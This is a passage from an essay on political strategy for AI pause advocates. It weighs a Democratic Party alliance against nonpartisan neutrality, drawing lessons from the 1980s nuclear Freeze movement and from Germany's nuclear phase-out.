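Supporters of a party alliance can accept most of this advice and still object that a movement needs a party to turn its demands into law. The Freeze had petitions, bishops, referendums and polls on its side in 1982, but they did not eliminate any weapons. The MX limit, the anti-satellite ban and the testing law all depended on a Democratic majority in the House. That majority had powers that a nonpartisan movement lacks. Its committee chairs chose which bills to hear, its leaders found time for votes, and liberal Democrats could threaten Aspin's job as chairman.

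The objection is stronger for AI because activists need a new law and cannot just block spending. In a 2023 comment on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison named the shortage of elite political allies as a key reason for pessimism about AI protests. He thought the protests were, for now, more likely to change public opinion than to achieve a pause. Sanders has since become such an ally, but the leaders who control the Senate's schedule have not.

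The Democrats would still form an AI policy if pause advocates stayed away from the party. In July, former Obama and Biden officials launched the American Innovation Policy Forum to define a center-left position on AI before 2028, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). They plan to hold listening sessions around the country. If pause advocates do not take part, the party will hear mainly from people who want other policies.

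Neutrality can also give politicians in both parties an excuse to do nothing. In 1983 senators could vote against the freeze and then show support for the build-down, which the Senate did not adopt. A movement that thanks politicians for their concern but never punishes them for inaction could also get shows of support that lead to nothing.

German nuclear policy supports this argument up to a point. The Greens grew out of the antinuclear movement and pushed the Social Democrats to oppose nuclear energy. The two parties governed together from 1998 to 2005 and decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. Merkel's government weakened that decision after it took power, and the final phase-out came only when Merkel, a conservative, changed course, so the policy's survival depended on the two parties' political opponents.

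Legislation faces higher barriers in the United States than it did in Germany, because the president can veto it. An AI bill may need Democrats to reach a vote, but Republicans, or a president who agrees with them, will decide whether it becomes law before 2029.

Activists can use a party's power without making its victory their main goal. They could help Pallone or Trahan with a bill, campaign for a few members who have taken risks, and back a Republican who takes similar risks. This is close to how the testing law passed, with Kopetski in the House and Hatfield in the Senate. This approach would be harder to maintain in 2028 if the Democratic nominee promised a pause and the Republican opposed one. Freeze Voter faced that situation in 1984, and activists would have good reason to work for the Democrat again, but they could still limit the staff, donors and local groups they committed to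 the race.
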